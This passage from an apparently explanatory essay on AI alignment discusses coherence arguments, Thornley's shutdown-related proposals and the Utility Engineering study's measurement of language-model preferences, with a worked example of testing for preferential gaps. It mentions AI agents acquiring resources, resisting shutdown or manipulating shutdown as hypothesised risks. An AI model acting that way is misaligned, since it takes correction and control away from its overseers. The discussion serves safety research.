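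It has difficulties, though. The second agent has to predict what the reference agent would do, and it copies the reference agent's harmful acts as well as its useful ones unless someone excludes them. Thornley's worry about teaching an agent not to manipulate shutdown applies here too, because the list of forbidden actions has to be right. Wentworth would probably add that such an agent is a short-range maximizer and that all its long-range planning comes from the agent it copies. But the post does counter the direct inference from "maximizes expected utility" to "acquires resources and resists shutdown". That inference needs a claim about what the agent values, which no coherence theorem provides.

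### Measuring the preferences of language models

Researchers can also ask how existing systems choose. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, gave language models pairs of short descriptions of outcomes and made them pick the one they preferred. They used about 500 outcomes and asked each question in both orders, so that a model that always picked whichever option came first would count as undecided. They then fitted a model in which each outcome x has a utility with mean μₓ and standard deviation σₓ, and the chance of picking x over y is

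Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Larger models chose more decisively, and a utility function fitted their choices better. Their preferences also contained fewer cycles. In the largest models, the probability that three outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%, whereas answering at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

That is fairly good evidence against cyclic preferences in those models, at least when they answer this type of question. It is much weaker evidence for Completeness, because the models have to pick one of two outcomes even if they can't compare them. If a model's answers split evenly, the method assigns the outcomes similar average utilities, just as it would if the model were indifferent between them.

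A good statistical fit doesn't rule out a gap either. Suppose that a model always picks the egg with a dollar over the plain egg, but chooses about evenly between either of these and the album. The formula can fit these choices by representing the gap as an unusually noisy utility for the album. Let the plain egg's utility have a mean of 0 and that of the egg with a dollar a mean of 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and let the album's have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 10. The model should then pick the egg with a dollar over the plain egg almost every time, and the album over the plain egg 52% of the time.

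An experimenter could expose it by adding a dollar to the album as well. For a model to reliably choose the album with a dollar over the album alone, the two albums would need standard deviations that are small compared with the difference between their means. The same is true of the eggs, and no set of numbers can meet both conditions and also give an even split between every egg and every album. A test for Completeness should therefore include slightly better versions of both options and check whether the fit gets worse.

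One commenter on Thornley's essay doubted that such a test would find real gaps, arguing that people are only ever roughly indifferent and ignore differences too small to matter, such as a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of an extra dollar. But an agent that ignores small differences should ignore them everywhere. If it reliably chooses an egg with a dollar over an egg without one, the dollar isn't too small to notice, and its failure to decide between egg and album needs another explanation.

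Training also affects the answer, as the shutdown experiments showed. Measurements of currently released models are therefore evidence of what ordinary training tends to produce, which is relevant to the argument from simplicity, but they can't show that a model trained to have preferential gaps couldn't keep them.
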